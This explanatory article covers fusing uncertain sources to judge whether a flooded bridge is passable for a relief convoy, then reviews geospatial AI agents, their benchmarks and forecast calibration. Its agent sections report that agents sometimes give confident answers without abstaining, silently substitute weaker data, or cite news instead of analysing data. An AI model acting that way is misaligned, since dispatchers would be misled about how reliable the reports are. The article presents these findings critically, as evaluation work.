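Often nobody knows whether the mast failed. Suppose that with a working mast the trucks are silent on 80 percent of impassable mornings and 20 percent of passable ones, which gives the ratio of 4. If the mast has an even chance of being down regardless of the state of the bridge, the probability of silence is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 on an impassable morning and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 on a passable one. The ratio falls to 1.5 and the odds that the bridge is impassable fall to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. This is below the midpoint between 40 percent (mast down) and 73 percent (mast working) because silence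 makes it more likely that the mast was down.

Someone who carelessly started from the 20 percent base rate would get 60 percent from the radar alone, instead of 40.

### Discounting old observations

The ratio of 6 for the radar already accounts for the image's age. Suppose that when the satellite passes, the map shows water at 85 percent of impassable crossings and 10 percent of passable ones. For the bridge at 18:00 on Monday, the ratio would be 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5.

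The convoy needs the ratio for 08:00 on Tuesday, so the agency has to know how often the bridge changes state overnight. Suppose that, of the 10 impassable mornings in the log, 8 followed an evening when the bridge was already impassable. So did 2 of the 90 passable mornings. The chance that the evening map shows water is then

before an impassable morning: 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70

before a passable morning: (2/90) × 0.85 + (88/90) × 0.10 ≈ 0.117.

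Dividing the first by the second gives 6. The same image is even less useful for a convoy on Wednesday morning. If only 5 of the 10 impassable mornings had been impassable 38 hours earlier, along with 5 of the 90 passable ones, the ratio would drop to about 3.4, and the radar alone would give a 27 percent chance of an impassable morning. As an observation ages, its ratio moves towards 1, where the observation no longer changes the estimate.

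Measured quantities such as a river's level need a slightly different method. Each estimate comes with a variance, which is its expected squared error, and engineers increase the variance as the estimate ages. Pedroso, Batista and Heemels (2026), in *Overlapping Covariance Intersection*, do this for moving vehicles by adding a fixed amount at each time step to account for drift. For a river, suppose a gauge reading has a typical error of 20 cm, so its variance is 0.04 square metres, and drift in the level adds 0.01 to the variance every hour. After 14 hours the variance is 0.18 and the typical error is 42 cm. An estimate's weight is normally inversely proportional to its variance, so a fresh reading from the same gauge should count 4.5 times as much as the 14-hour-old one.

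How quickly an observation goes out of date depends on the thing observed. A river level can be useless after a day, and a truck's position after ten minutes. A bridge survey usually stays valid for years, unless a flood moves the riverbed. A system that applies one expiry time to every feed will discard valid surveys or keep outdated truck positions.

### How reports come back as confirmation

Double counting is hardest to spot when sources repeat one another. For example, a charity might post that a bridge is out. Local radio repeats the report, a UN bulletin cites the radio, and the charity's own system treats the bulletin as independent confirmation. If the original post should have multiplied the odds by 3, counting the post, radio report and bulletin separately multiplies them by 27. An initial 10 percent chance that the bridge is out then rises to 75 percent instead of 25 percent.

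Engineers call it data incest when a system counts the same data more than once. *Avoiding Data Incest*, a tutorial for the open-source tracking library Stone Soup, reproduces the problem in a small simulation where two sensors watch three moving targets. The first sensor sends its data straight to a main node and also to a second node, which merges it with the other sensor's data and passes the result to the main node. The first sensor's data therefore reaches the main node twice. The tutorial compares this with a run that omits the link between the first sensor and the second node. Both runs start from identical measurements, but the one with the extra link produces a smaller uncertainty. The tutorial warns that a naive observer may mistake this overconfidence for better performance.

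The extra link can also make the estimate worse. Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024), in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection*, simulated a car and a truck that tracked a van approaching a road junction, each with its own sensor, and exchanged estimates. When the car combined the estimates as if they were independent, the result was fairly accurate at first. But each vehicle was repeatedly getting its own information back from the other, so the combined estimate grew too confident and gave new measurements too little weight. When the van turned left, this estimate overshot the turn, while one that allowed for the shared information followed the van. Forsling and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single simulated example, though they consider it typical. It doesn't show how often an added source does harm in a real relief or military system.

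Estimates can share errors even when the teams producing them share no data. Two teams might estimate a river's level separately at midnight and project it forward to morning. If a dam upstream releases water at 02:00, both projections will be too low by the same amount. Forsling and colleagues list such shared disturbances as one of three main causes of correlation, alongside shared information and sensors that interfere with each other. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) adds reliance on the same map, a cause that matters for mapping systems. If two flood products both use an old elevation model that puts a road a metre too high, both can wrongly show the road as dry.

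Overconfidence can make a place look safe as well as dangerous. Suppose an estimate at another bridge puts the river 20 cm below the deck, with a typical error of 40 cm. If errors follow the usual bell curve, there is about a 31 percent chance that the water is over the deck. If four agencies pass on that estimate under their own names, and a system averages the four copies as if they were independent, it will give the same river level but halve the typical error to 20 cm. The chance of water over the deck then appears to fall to 16 percent.

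The best remedy for double counting is to record where each item came from and count it once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that systems exchange the new information in their measurements instead of their full conclusions, because the new information is closer to independent. It also recommends comparing actual errors with stated uncertainties. If new measurements repeatedly fall outside the range the system predicted, someone has probably overlooked a correlation or a timing error.

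### Covariance intersection

Nobody can trace every link in a large network, so the correlation between estimates may be unknown. Covariance intersection is a way to combine them safely in that case. Noack, Sijs and colleagues credit it to Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann, who published it in 1997. It applies to measured quantities, such as positions and river levels, not to yes-or-no claims.

For two independent estimates *x*₁ and *x*₂ with variances *P*₁ and *P*₂, the usual rule adds the inverse variances:

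1/*P* = 1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₂.

An inverse variance measures how much information an estimate holds, so this rule adds up the information. If both estimates contain the same information, the sum contains it twice. Covariance intersection instead takes a weighted average of the two, with a weight *ω* between 0 and 1:

1/*P* = *ω*/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*)/*P*₂

*x* = *P* × (*ω x*₁/*P*₁ + (1 − *ω*) *x*₂/*P*₂).

Because the weights add up to 1, shared information counts only once. For quantities with several components, such as a position on a map, *P*₁ and *P*₂ become tables of variances and covariances (covariance matrices), but the formulas keep the same form. The user usually chooses the *ω* that minimizes the final uncertainty. Forsling and colleagues prove that the stated uncertainty is then never too small, whatever the correlation between the two estimates. This holds only if the stated uncertainty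 of each original estimate is not too small, because covariance intersection doesn't correct errors in those figures.

Suppose the agency has lost contact with a truck and has two estimates of its position. One has a variance of 1 square kilometre east to west and 9 north to south, and the other has 9 east to west and 1 north to south. If the estimates are independent, their inverse variances add up to 1 + 1/9 in each direction, so the combined variance is 0.9. Covariance intersection with *ω* = ½ halves the information and gives a variance of 1.8. The typical error in each direction is then 1.34 km instead of 0.95 km, so a search party has about twice the area to cover. That error is still much smaller than the 3 km typical error of each original estimate in its less certain direction.

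That case is favourable because each estimate is strong where the other is weak. When both estimates are of a single number, covariance intersection simply returns the one with the smaller variance. If the variances are 1 and 4, it returns the first estimate unchanged, because the second might contain no information that isn't already in the first. *State Estimation* (2026) gives this as the method's drawback, since treating all the data as totally correlated prevents it from benefiting from information that really is independent.

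Another example from Forsling and colleagues shows that an extra source may add little and can even make the estimate worse. The first estimate has a variance of 1 in both directions, for a total of 2. The second has variances of 10 and 0.5. If the two are independent, combining them lowers the total to 1.24. Covariance intersection with the best weight lowers it from 2 by less than 0.1%. With equal weights, which are quicker to compute, covariance intersection raises the total to 2.48, which is worse than using the first estimate alone.

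Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved in *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations* that no method gives a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. It isn't necessarily the best method for three or more estimates, and a tighter guarantee is possible when part of the correlation is known. One extension, split covariance intersection, separates each estimate into a part known to be independent and a part that may not be, and allows for unknown correlation only in the second. Pedroso and colleagues extend the approach to cases where several sources each supply limits on part of the correlation.

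For yes-or-no questions like the convoy's, a rough equivalent is to keep only the strongest report from any group that may share an origin. If the radar, forecast, trucks and prices might all be connected, that means using the radar alone, at 40 percent. If the truck data is in fact independent, this is too cautious and understates the danger by 33 percentage points. It is usually worth checking whether two sources share an origin before choosing a formula that assumes they do.

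### When sources contradict each other

Sometimes sources give answers that can't both be true. One well-known way to combine them is Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets a system assign part of the belief from each source to "don't know" instead of dividing it all among the possible answers. If radar can't map a town, for example, "don't know" makes clear that the radar provides no evidence about flooding there, whereas a 50 percent probability would look like an estimate based on evidence.

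Dempster's rule combines two sources by pairing each answer from one with each answer from the other and multiplying the beliefs assigned to them. If the two answers are compatible, the product counts as support for what they have in common. The rule discards the products of contradictory pairs, which add up to *k*, and divides the rest by 1 − *k* so that they total 1.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that this can produce absurd results. His example used two doctors and a patient, but two inspectors and a bridge show the same problem. The first inspector is 90 percent sure that the bridge is standing and dry, and gives 10 percent to its having collapsed. The second is 90 percent sure that it is standing but flooded, and also gives 10 percent to collapse. Each rules out the other's preferred answer, so their only overlap is on collapse, at 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The rule discards the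 other 99 percent as conflict and divides 0.01 by 0.01, which makes collapse certain even though both inspectors thought it unlikely.

The answer would be the same even if each inspector had given collapse only one chance in a million. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) describes this as harder to accept than the original example, because the result no longer depends on the probabilities the inspectors gave.

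Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the inputs are at fault. If both inspectors are infallible about what they rule out, collapse is the only possibility left, and Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same zeros. Real inspectors are fallible, so neither should assign zero to the other's answer. A system can correct for this by discounting, which moves part of each source's belief to "don't know". If it moves 10 percent, Dempster's rule gives a much more sensible result, with 41 percent for dry, 41 percent for flooded, 13 percent for collapse and 5 percent for "don't know".

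*Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting improves the inputs but does not fix the rule's fault when conflict stays high. In the example, the inspectors' reports still conflict on 80 percent of their combined belief after discounting. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Rolf Haenni, who defends Dempster's rule, solved only a modified version of Zadeh's example. Its remedies include rules that divide each piece of conflicting belief among the answers that caused it, in proportion to their support. One such rule gives dry and flooded about 49 percent each, and collapse 3 percent.

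Philippe Smets suggested a simpler change, which is to leave out the scaling. The 99 percent then remains as unexplained conflict, a sign that a source is wrong or that the true answer isn't on the list. The inspectors may have visited different bridges, for example. The rival rules all produce an answer, but they can't be used to identify which inspector was wrong. Smets's change is probably the most useful of the replies for an agency, because it gives someone a reason to telephone both inspectors.

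Averaging measured quantities can hide conflict too. Suppose one gauge puts a river 2 metres above its normal level and another puts it at 4 metres, each with a typical error of 40 cm. The usual rule for independent estimates gives 3 metres with a typical error of 28 cm. Neither gauge supports that figure, and the stated error is smaller than either gauge's because the rule ignores how far apart the readings are. Covariance union would also give 3 metres, but with a typical error of about 1.1 metres, which is large enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong.

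### What a single merged map hides

Most users see the combined estimate as one coloured map, which doesn't show whether the sources conflict or recent data is missing. For example, two squares may be the same shade of orange because each has a 50 percent chance of flooding. In the first, this morning's radar indicates a flood, but a driver has just phoned to report a dry road. In the second, nobody has checked for a week. Somebody needs to find out which source is wrong in the first square and get a new observation of the second.

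A merged map can also hide how old its parts are. To avoid gaps, mapping software often fills the cloudy parts of a new image with parts of older images. A flood may then appear to end in a straight line where Monday's image meets last Thursday's. A dispatcher who sends trucks along a road on the dry side of that line is relying on the road's condition last Thursday. A single "last updated" time makes this worse, because it normally gives the time of the newest piece.

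The merged map is still useful, since no dispatcher has time to read four feeds for every road in a district. But for each square, the system should also store when a sensor last observed it, how many separate origins the evidence has, and how far the sources disagree. The map should show this information, for example with paler colours for older observations and hatching where sources conflict. The original layers should stay available too, because nobody can recover them from the merged result.

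The convoy's dispatcher would learn more from two figures, 73 percent if the phone mast was working and 40 percent if it wasn't, than from "94 percent" alone. The difference may change the decision, depending on how bad a lost truck or a late delivery would be, and the dispatcher can phone the mast's operator to find out which figure applies.

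## Letting a language-model agent plan and run the analysis

In the bridge example so far, people chose the four sources, set the likelihood ratios and worked out which reports overlapped. A geospatial reasoning agent makes many of these choices itself, and any of them can be wrong even when the data are accurate.

Google's agent is the best documented. *Geospatial Reasoning* (Schottlander and Shekel, 2025) announced the project in April 2025 and promised "rapid, trustworthy answers". Its example is a crisis manager who asks, after a hurricane, what share of the buildings in each neighbourhood is damaged and how to prioritise relief. The demonstration ran in real time only because Google had detected the buildings and assessed the damage beforehand. Slonim and colleagues reported the first broad test of the agent in October 2026. They also looked at three commercial rivals, including one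 from Planet Labs, and found no published test results for any of them.

### The models and data behind the agent

Google Earth AI consists of a family of models and an agent that calls them. *Earth AI* (Bell, Aides and colleagues, 2025) sorts the models into three groups. Imagery models search overhead pictures for whatever the user describes in words. A population model condenses maps, search trends and figures on how busy places are into a set of numbers for each district. Environmental models forecast weather, floods and cyclones. The agent can also query public statistics, Google Maps and Earth Engine, Google's large archive of satellite and other gridded data.

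Bell and colleagues tested how much it helps to combine two of these models, one of the landscape and one of the population. They predicted 20 official disaster-risk scores for small areas of the United States, in counties they had kept out of the training data. Each model explained 54 percent of the variation on average, and together they explained 60 percent. For river flooding, each explained 26 percent and together they explained 29 percent. The gain is modest, probably because the two models contain much of the same information. However well an agent plans, errors in the models it calls will also affect its analysis.

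### From the question to the written answer

Suppose the relief agency connects its four feeds to an agent like Google's and asks whether ten loaded trucks can cross the bridge at 08:00. According to Slonim and colleagues, the agent reads descriptions of what its tools can and can't do, then plans the stages of the analysis before it fetches any data. For the convoy, a reasonable plan would be to locate the bridge, find the latest observation of water there, get the rainfall forecast, check whether trucks are crossing, and combine the results.

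The 2025 version of the agent had no separate planning stage. It chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one, which researchers call a reactive design. The weakness is that an early, possibly arbitrary choice can shape everything that follows. If the agent began with a web search and found a news story about the flood, it might never open the radar map.

After planning, the agent loads the skills it needs. A skill is a set of tools with written instructions for using them. The agent starts with only each skill's name and a short description, because language models choose tools less accurately from a long list. Over the whole evaluation, it loaded 23 skills and called 62 different tools. Loading a skill late forces the model to reprocess the conversation so far, so the agent has instructions to load skills early and together, based on what it expects to need. This pushes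 it to choose tools before it has seen much data.

A flood map can contain millions of pixels, far too many for a language model to read as text. The agent keeps such files in a separate workspace as "scratch datasets" and gives its tools a reference to the file. To find out about the bridge, it might write a short Python program that returns the values of the pixels near kilometre 40. The language model reads only those values. A person looking at the whole map might notice that the flood ends in a suspiciously straight line, but the agent will probably miss this unless one of its programs checks for it.

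The agent then works through the plan, which it may change as results arrive. It also has standing instructions for imperfect data:

- Don't fall back on a web search when a dedicated data source is available.
- Treat an empty result from an authoritative source as a finding, not a failure.
- Give up on a data request after more than three failed calls to the same tool.

The rule about empty results is risky for flood maps unless the agent also reads the exclusion mask.

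Finally, the agent writes up its answer. None of the standing instructions that Slonim and colleagues list tells it to check for double counting.

### Stopping or making do

By default, Google's agent does not run an analysis if a tool or dataset it needs is unavailable, to avoid spending money on work that is likely to fail. In "best effort" mode, it looks for the closest substitute, such as another satellite collection, a statistical table or published research. If a step still fails, it completes the rest and reports the substitutions and the resulting uncertainty.

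If the haulier's truck feed is down at 06:00, the agent would by default stop and tell the dispatcher. In best-effort mode, it might use the maize price instead. The radar and the price give odds of 12 to 9, or a 57 percent chance that the bridge is impassable, instead of the 73 percent from the radar and truck data. A note that "market data replaced vehicle positions" would not show the dispatcher that the replacement lowered the estimate by 16 percentage points.

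Slonim and colleagues ran every test in best-effort mode so that refusals wouldn't count as failures of reasoning. They also removed questions that were clearly impossible to answer, for example because the data were proprietary. These choices are sensible for measuring analytical skill, but they mean that the scores come from a mode the agent doesn't use by default, and that nobody has measured how well it recognises when it should stop.

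Results from other agents suggest that an instruction to stop may not be enough. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes an experiment with questions that agents could not answer from the passages they found. Two Qwen models and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 abstained on 24 percent of these questions with an ordinary search tool, and on 84 percent when the tool returned a refusal. For Anthropic's stronger models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the refusal raised the rate only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. Telling them in the prompt to abstain raised it to 17.3 percent. The experiment used text questions and did not include Google's agent, but an agency that relies on its agent to stop should still disconnect a feed on purpose to check that it does.

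*AgentAbstain* (2026) does not count an agent as abstaining if it acts first and adds a warning afterwards, or if it chooses between ambiguous options without asking the user. Google's test questions include an ambiguous one about how much of Buenos Aires is covered by buildings and how much land is available. The answer depends on whether the user means the city proper, which has almost no vacant land, or the surrounding metropolitan area, which has plenty. Google's scoring lets the agent pick any reasonable boundary without penalty, even though a planner who meant the other one would get a competent answer about the wrong area.

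### GeoExpertQueries: comparing the agent with experts

In Google's earlier test, Bell and colleagues asked the 2025 agent 100 factual questions. It scored 0.82 out of 1, against 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with search, maps and code. They also gave the agent ten crisis scenarios. But it was hard to tell from the test whether the agent had analysed any data or had only summarised what was already on the web.

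GeoExpertQueries, the main new benchmark, addresses this by scoring the agent's work rather than its answer. Gemini drafted the questions from notes on real projects, and Google staff with geospatial expertise edited them. One question requires the agent to compare radar images from before and after the 2022 floods in Pakistan to tell flooded buildings from collapsed ones, then overlay poverty maps to decide where reconstruction grants should go first.

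For each question, three outside experts independently wrote out the steps they would take, without knowing what tools Google's agent had. A language model then merged the three workflows into one reference, except on four questions where the experts' methods were incompatible. On one of these, about water quality, two experts wanted to measure the water's cloudiness by satellite, while the third would accept only measurements taken at the intakes. Slonim and colleagues kept 76 of the 101 questions for the final test.

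They compared four set-ups built on the same model. The first was the model alone. The second added web search, Google Maps look-ups and Python without internet access. The third had all the agent's geospatial skills and tools but no planning stage or standing instructions, and the fourth was the full agent. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the average scores over three runs were:

| Benchmark | Model alone | With basic tools | With geospatial tools | Full agent |
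|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoExpertQueries | 0 | 3.3 | 52.2 | 62.7 |
| GeoKTools | 40.5 | 40.0 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| CBGB | 12.9 | 19.7 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| UnivEARTH | 93.6 | 98.3 | 98.8 | 98.1 |

Each benchmark has its own scoring scheme, so the figures are comparable only within a row. On GeoExpertQueries, a language model compares the agent's actions with the experts' workflow. It gives full marks if any departures make the answer at most slightly less useful to an expert, half marks if they make it significantly less useful, and none if they ruin it. A score of 62.7 is therefore an average mark, not the percentage of answers that were right. An agent that earned half marks on every question would score 50.

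Most of the improvement comes from the geospatial tools. The model alone scores zero because the judge gives no credit for facts recalled from memory. Planning and the standing instructions add 10.5 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash, for about three cents more per question in model fees. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the score falls from 50.8 to 47.6 when they are added. Even with Flash, the benefit depends on the subject. The score rises from 45.6 to 66.0 on natural hazards but falls from 71.4 to 65.6 on site selection and urban planning, a drop small enough to be chance. An agency can't assume that a planning stage will help with its own model and questions.

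The judge's marks need checking too, so Slonim and colleagues asked three experts to rate 69 of the agents' records against the same reference workflows. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how much raters disagree with how much they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. The experts reached 0.56, so they disagreed 44 percent as much as they would have by chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Adding the automatic judge as a fourth rater gave 0.57. The judge therefore agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. This low agreement matters less for an average over 76 questions than for the mark on any one of them.

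A high mark also doesn't show that the answer was correct. The judge is instructed not to assess whether the final numbers or conclusions are right, and not to penalise overconfident wording. On the convoy question, an agent that fetched the right data and combined them sensibly might get full marks whether it reported 94 percent or 40 percent. Slonim and colleagues acknowledge that their results establish "process alignment rather than outcome correctness", and say that experts should treat the agent's output as a first draft. A different kind of test is needed to check whether such answers turn out true and whether the stated confidence is calibrated.

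The scoring rules for *GeoFaham* (2026), another agent for disaster response, penalise unsupported results that the agent presents with high confidence, as well as vague statements of uncertainty that don't identify the actual limitation. The agent would lose marks for writing "results may be subject to error" rather than a specific limitation such as "the radar image is 14 hours old".

Google also tested its own agent. Its staff prepared the questions, and the judge is Gemini 3.8 Flash, which also powers the best-scoring set-up. Several precautions reduce the concern. The experts didn't know the agent's tools, those who rated the records didn't know which system had produced them, and Google has released 25 of the questions and the judge's instructions. The scoring is unlikely to explain the large gap between having geospatial tools and not having them. The smaller gain from planning deserves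 more caution until someone outside Google repeats the test.

### Three benchmarks with fixed answers

The other three benchmarks do check the answers. GeoKTools, also by Google, generates questions from templates, and a program can compute the answers. One question is which Nebraska county is farthest from the Carhenge landmark, and what that county's median age was in 2019. The full agent scores 85.9 on the 220 test questions and does about as well when a question needs four types of tool as when it needs one. Google's experts wrote the templates around the agent's own tools, so the agent should have some advantage. The model alone scores 40.5, largely because near misses earn partial credit.

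CBGB, the Cloud-Based Geospatial Benchmark, is the best evidence that the agent gets answers right. Outside specialists wrote the questions, each answer is a single number, and a response counts as correct only if it matches to two significant figures. The full agent scores 86.4% on 44 questions, and no set-up without geospatial tools reaches 20%. The agent is still wrong on about one question in seven, even though these questions are much better specified than those a relief agency would ask. When Slonim and colleagues rescored the answers with partial credit, the set-ups without geospatial tools gained 31 to 41 percentage points. A model with no access to the data can often produce a plausible figure, so an answer that looks about right is poor evidence that the agent measured anything.

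Four of CBGB's reference answers were out of date because the European Space Agency's Sentinel-2 images had been reprocessed and, in one case, the official boundary of a protected area had moved. Slonim and colleagues corrected the answers before the test. Otherwise, an agent could have lost marks for using current data. An agency that checks a new agent against last year's reports will face the same problem.

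UnivEARTH has stopped being useful for a different reason, which is that a model can now answer most of its questions without any data. Its 140 yes-or-no questions are drawn from articles by NASA's Earth Observatory. In early 2025 the best systems got about 33 percent right when they had to work from satellite data. Gemini 3.8 Flash now gets 93.6 percent with no data at all, apparently because it has learned the published findings. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full agent scores 89.5 percent, while the same model with only a web search scores 96.7 percent. The agent more often attempted the satellite analysis, which sometimes failed, while the simpler set-up could look up the answer. Looking up the answer won't work for the convoy, because no published article covers the state of the bridge on Tuesday morning.

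### How these agents go wrong

Cazares warns that every automated decision in such a workflow can introduce bias and error. In her example, a manager asks which neighbourhoods a hurricane damaged most. The agent first uses weather models and maps to define the region to search, then fetches images, finds buildings, scores the damage and ranks the neighbourhoods. If the agent draws the region too small, a badly damaged neighbourhood outside it will be missing from the ranking, however accurate the later steps are.

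Google's test records show a related problem, in which the agent searches for an answer instead of analysing data. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and no planning stage, the agent began a third of its runs on natural hazards by loading only the web search skill. Most of those runs never analysed any data and scored below 10 on average. If asked which districts a flood hit hardest, such an agent may instead report the districts that journalists visited. The full agent largely avoids this problem because its plan and instructions direct it to dedicated data sources.

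The full agent has the opposite weakness. When a search for places came back empty or an air-quality history was unavailable, it tended to settle too early for a weaker substitute and finish its planned steps, while the version without a plan more often wrote its own code or found another source. Slonim and colleagues give the example of using a whole district's population instead of the population inside the flooded area. If 200,000 people live in the district and 20,000 of them in the flooded part, a relief agency that relied on the district figure would order ten times as much food as it needed.

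Some agents also follow the plan too closely. The agent writes its plan before it has seen any data, so it can't foresee every step. The experts' workflows often include steps that the question doesn't mention, such as excluding lakes and rivers before measuring how much land is free for building. Gemini 3.8 Flash departed from its plan more readily to add such steps, and ran 5.4 Python programs per question, compared with 3.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Slonim and colleagues think this explains why planning helped only Flash. Their explanation is plausible given the records, but they didn't test the plan separately from the standing instructions, so either could be responsible.

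These problems are hard to fix together. The rule against repeated calls to a tool saves time and money in everyday use, but it can stop the agent just before it finds better data. Without limits, agents can waste their whole budget. In early trials, the model with only basic tools rarely concluded that it couldn't answer. It kept rewording searches for data nobody had published and running programs that needed an internet connection it didn't have. Slonim and colleagues had to cap it at 25 searches per question.

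### Tests from outside Google

Several research groups tested other agents in 2026 and found much lower success rates. For *GISAgentBench*, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) took 349 tasks from a forum where professionals ask for help with geographic information systems (GIS), the standard software for analysing maps. They changed the places and data in each task so that models couldn't recall the published solution. To solve a task, an agent had to produce a file that matched the reference within set tolerances. The best of the six models solved 32.7 percent of the tasks.

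Long chains of steps help to explain a figure like this. The reference solutions take 11.7 tool calls on average. If each call had a 91 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all of them right would be

0.91^11.7 ≈ 0.33, or 33 percent.

Real errors aren't independent, but the calculation shows how an agent that usually gets each step right can still produce a wrong final result most of the time. Many of the failed outputs were close to the reference. Agents got shapes right far more often than numbers or complete lists, so a map may look correct while the table behind it is missing districts.

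Pothuri and colleagues also stress that an analysis can run without an error message and still be wrong. Maps use different coordinate systems, for example, some in degrees and others in metres. If an agent overlays two layers without converting one of them, every distance and overlap it calculates afterwards may be wrong. GIS experts had marked such problems in each task beforehand, and mismatched coordinates and faulty shapes did the most damage. A language model, Claude Fable 5, produced the benchmark's reference solutions, which is a weakness, although three experts traced them by hand.

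*TerraLogic* (Yan, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 545 tasks that start from satellite, radar or infrared images. The best model, GPT-4o, gave the right final answer to 25.7 percent of them, and to only 9.8 percent of the longest tasks that combined several kinds of analysis. It picked the right tool 72 percent of the time but gave it the right settings only 24 percent of the time. A dispatcher's agent could similarly be right to choose a flood map but request the map for the wrong day. Yan and colleagues used older models in an agent they designed, so the scores probably understate what current systems can do. It is still worth testing whether newer systems choose the right tool but use it incorrectly.

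The most common failures differ between tests. In TerraLogic, GPT-4o's errors were mostly badly formatted tool calls (42 percent) and misread images (41 percent). *GeoNatureAgent Benchmark* (2026) covers nine models on environmental questions and attributes 68 percent of 1,429 failed runs to tool calls the agent never made, and only 9.7 percent to extracting the wrong data. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since TerraLogic depends heavily on reading images.

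None of these groups tested Google's agent, and their tasks, models and scoring differ from Google's. The 32.7 percent on GISAgentBench therefore doesn't contradict the 86.4 percent on CBGB. It does show that success on one set of well-specified questions is a poor guide to success on another. Before relying on an agent for convoys, the agency would do better to try it on some of the 100 flood mornings in its log, giving it only the data available at the time. The log records whether the bridge was under water each morning, so the agency can check the agent's answers as well as its method.

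## Testing whether the judgements turn out right

To test whether 73 percent was a good estimate for the bridge, the agency needs forecasts from many mornings, each with a stated probability and a known outcome. One morning isn't enough, because a bridge with a 73 percent chance of being impassable should still be passable about one time in four. A high score on Google's main benchmark wouldn't show that the estimate was good either, because that benchmark scores the agent's method.

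### Setting up the test

The agency should write the questions before anyone can know the answers. "Will a truck carrying 20 tonnes be able to cross at 08:00 on Tuesday?" is a better question than "Will the crossing be difficult on Tuesday?", because people will argue afterwards about what counts as difficult. The agency also needs to name the person who will decide the answer. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts against events. About 20 percent of the forecasts with a numerical probability had no clear outcome, usually because the analyst hadn't defined the event precisely enough.

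The system's probability then goes into a dated record that nobody can edit. Every morning has to count, including those when the system gave no answer, or skipping the hard ones will make the system look good. The agency later scores the forecasts and compares them with forecasts from a simple rule and from its own analysts for the same mornings. The analysts need the same data and the same deadline, because a dispatcher who forecasts at 07:30 has an unfair advantage over a system that reported at 06:00.

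### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a system gives a 90 percent chance in each of 100 cases, and 70 of the events happen. It is badly calibrated, since 90 of them should have happened. The Brier score, the usual measure for such forecasts, puts a number on the error. It is the average of

(*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. In this example the 70 successes cost (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 each and the 30 failures cost (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 each:

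(70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25.

If the system had given 70 percent every time, it would have scored (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21. As *AIA Forecaster* (2025) points out, anyone can score 0.25 by giving 50 percent for everything. The overconfident system did no better, although it favoured the correct outcome in 70 of 100 cases.

| Forecasts | Events that happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
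| 90% in all 100 cases | 70 | 0.25 |
| 50% in all 100 cases | 70 | 0.25 |
| 70% in all 100 cases | 70 | 0.21 |
| 90% in 60 cases, 40% in the other 40 | 54 of the 60, 16 of the 40 | 0.15 |

The systems in the last two rows are both perfectly calibrated, but only the one in the last row is much use to a dispatcher, who can't plan around a forecast that is 70 percent every day. What it adds is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't. Mandel and Barnes split the Brier score accordingly:

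Brier score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score for always stating the base rate. It equals the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The overconfident system has no discrimination and a miscalibration of (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04, so its score is again 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The system in the last row has a discrimination of 0.06 and no miscalibration, so its score is 0.21 − 0.06 = 0.15.

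Small samples can mislead. If a system gives an event a 90 percent chance on each of 20 mornings and the event happens on 16 of them, the system may look overconfident, but a perfectly calibrated one would see 16 or fewer about 13 percent of the time. Twenty mornings in the same flood are even weaker evidence, because one misjudgement about the river can distort all 20 forecasts.

### A simple rule to beat

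The convoy's bridge was impassable on 10 of the 100 mornings in the agency's log, so a rule that always forecasts a 10 percent chance scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. That looks far better than 0.21, but the rule takes no more skill and scores better only because the event is rarer. *Can LLMs Predict the Future* (2026) makes the same point about language models and therefore compares their scores on 3,000 resolved prediction-market questions with that of a base-rate forecast.

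A system can beat the base rate and still do worse than a simple rule based on the previous evening. In the log, the bridge was impassable on 8 of the 10 mornings that followed an impassable evening and on 2 of the 90 that followed a passable one. A rule that puts the chance of an impassable bridge at 80 percent after an impassable evening and 2 percent otherwise scores about 0.036. A vendor whose system scores 0.05 could truthfully claim to have cut the base rate's error by 44 percent, but the agency would do better to phone a resident each evening, ask whether loaded trucks are getting across, and apply the rule. The rule has a small advantage here because its percentages come from the same log, so the agency should compare the two on new mornings.

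Simple rules also do well on harder subjects. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) used 660 cases from 22 countries to test forecasts of whether deaths in a conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level within a month. It scored the forecasts by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of escalations caught, and is 1 for a perfect forecaster. A short statistical formula based on eleven features of the recent violence scored 0.402. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.374, and GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as a rule that predicts escalation every time.

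Both language models are old by late-2026 standards, and they received only the country's name and the dates. But when Nemkova gave them the recent trend in violent events, their scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict* (2025) found that retrieved evidence improved some measures, particularly for monthly forecasts. An extra feed may not help a language model, so an agency should test the system with and without the feed.

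### Why tests on past events mislead

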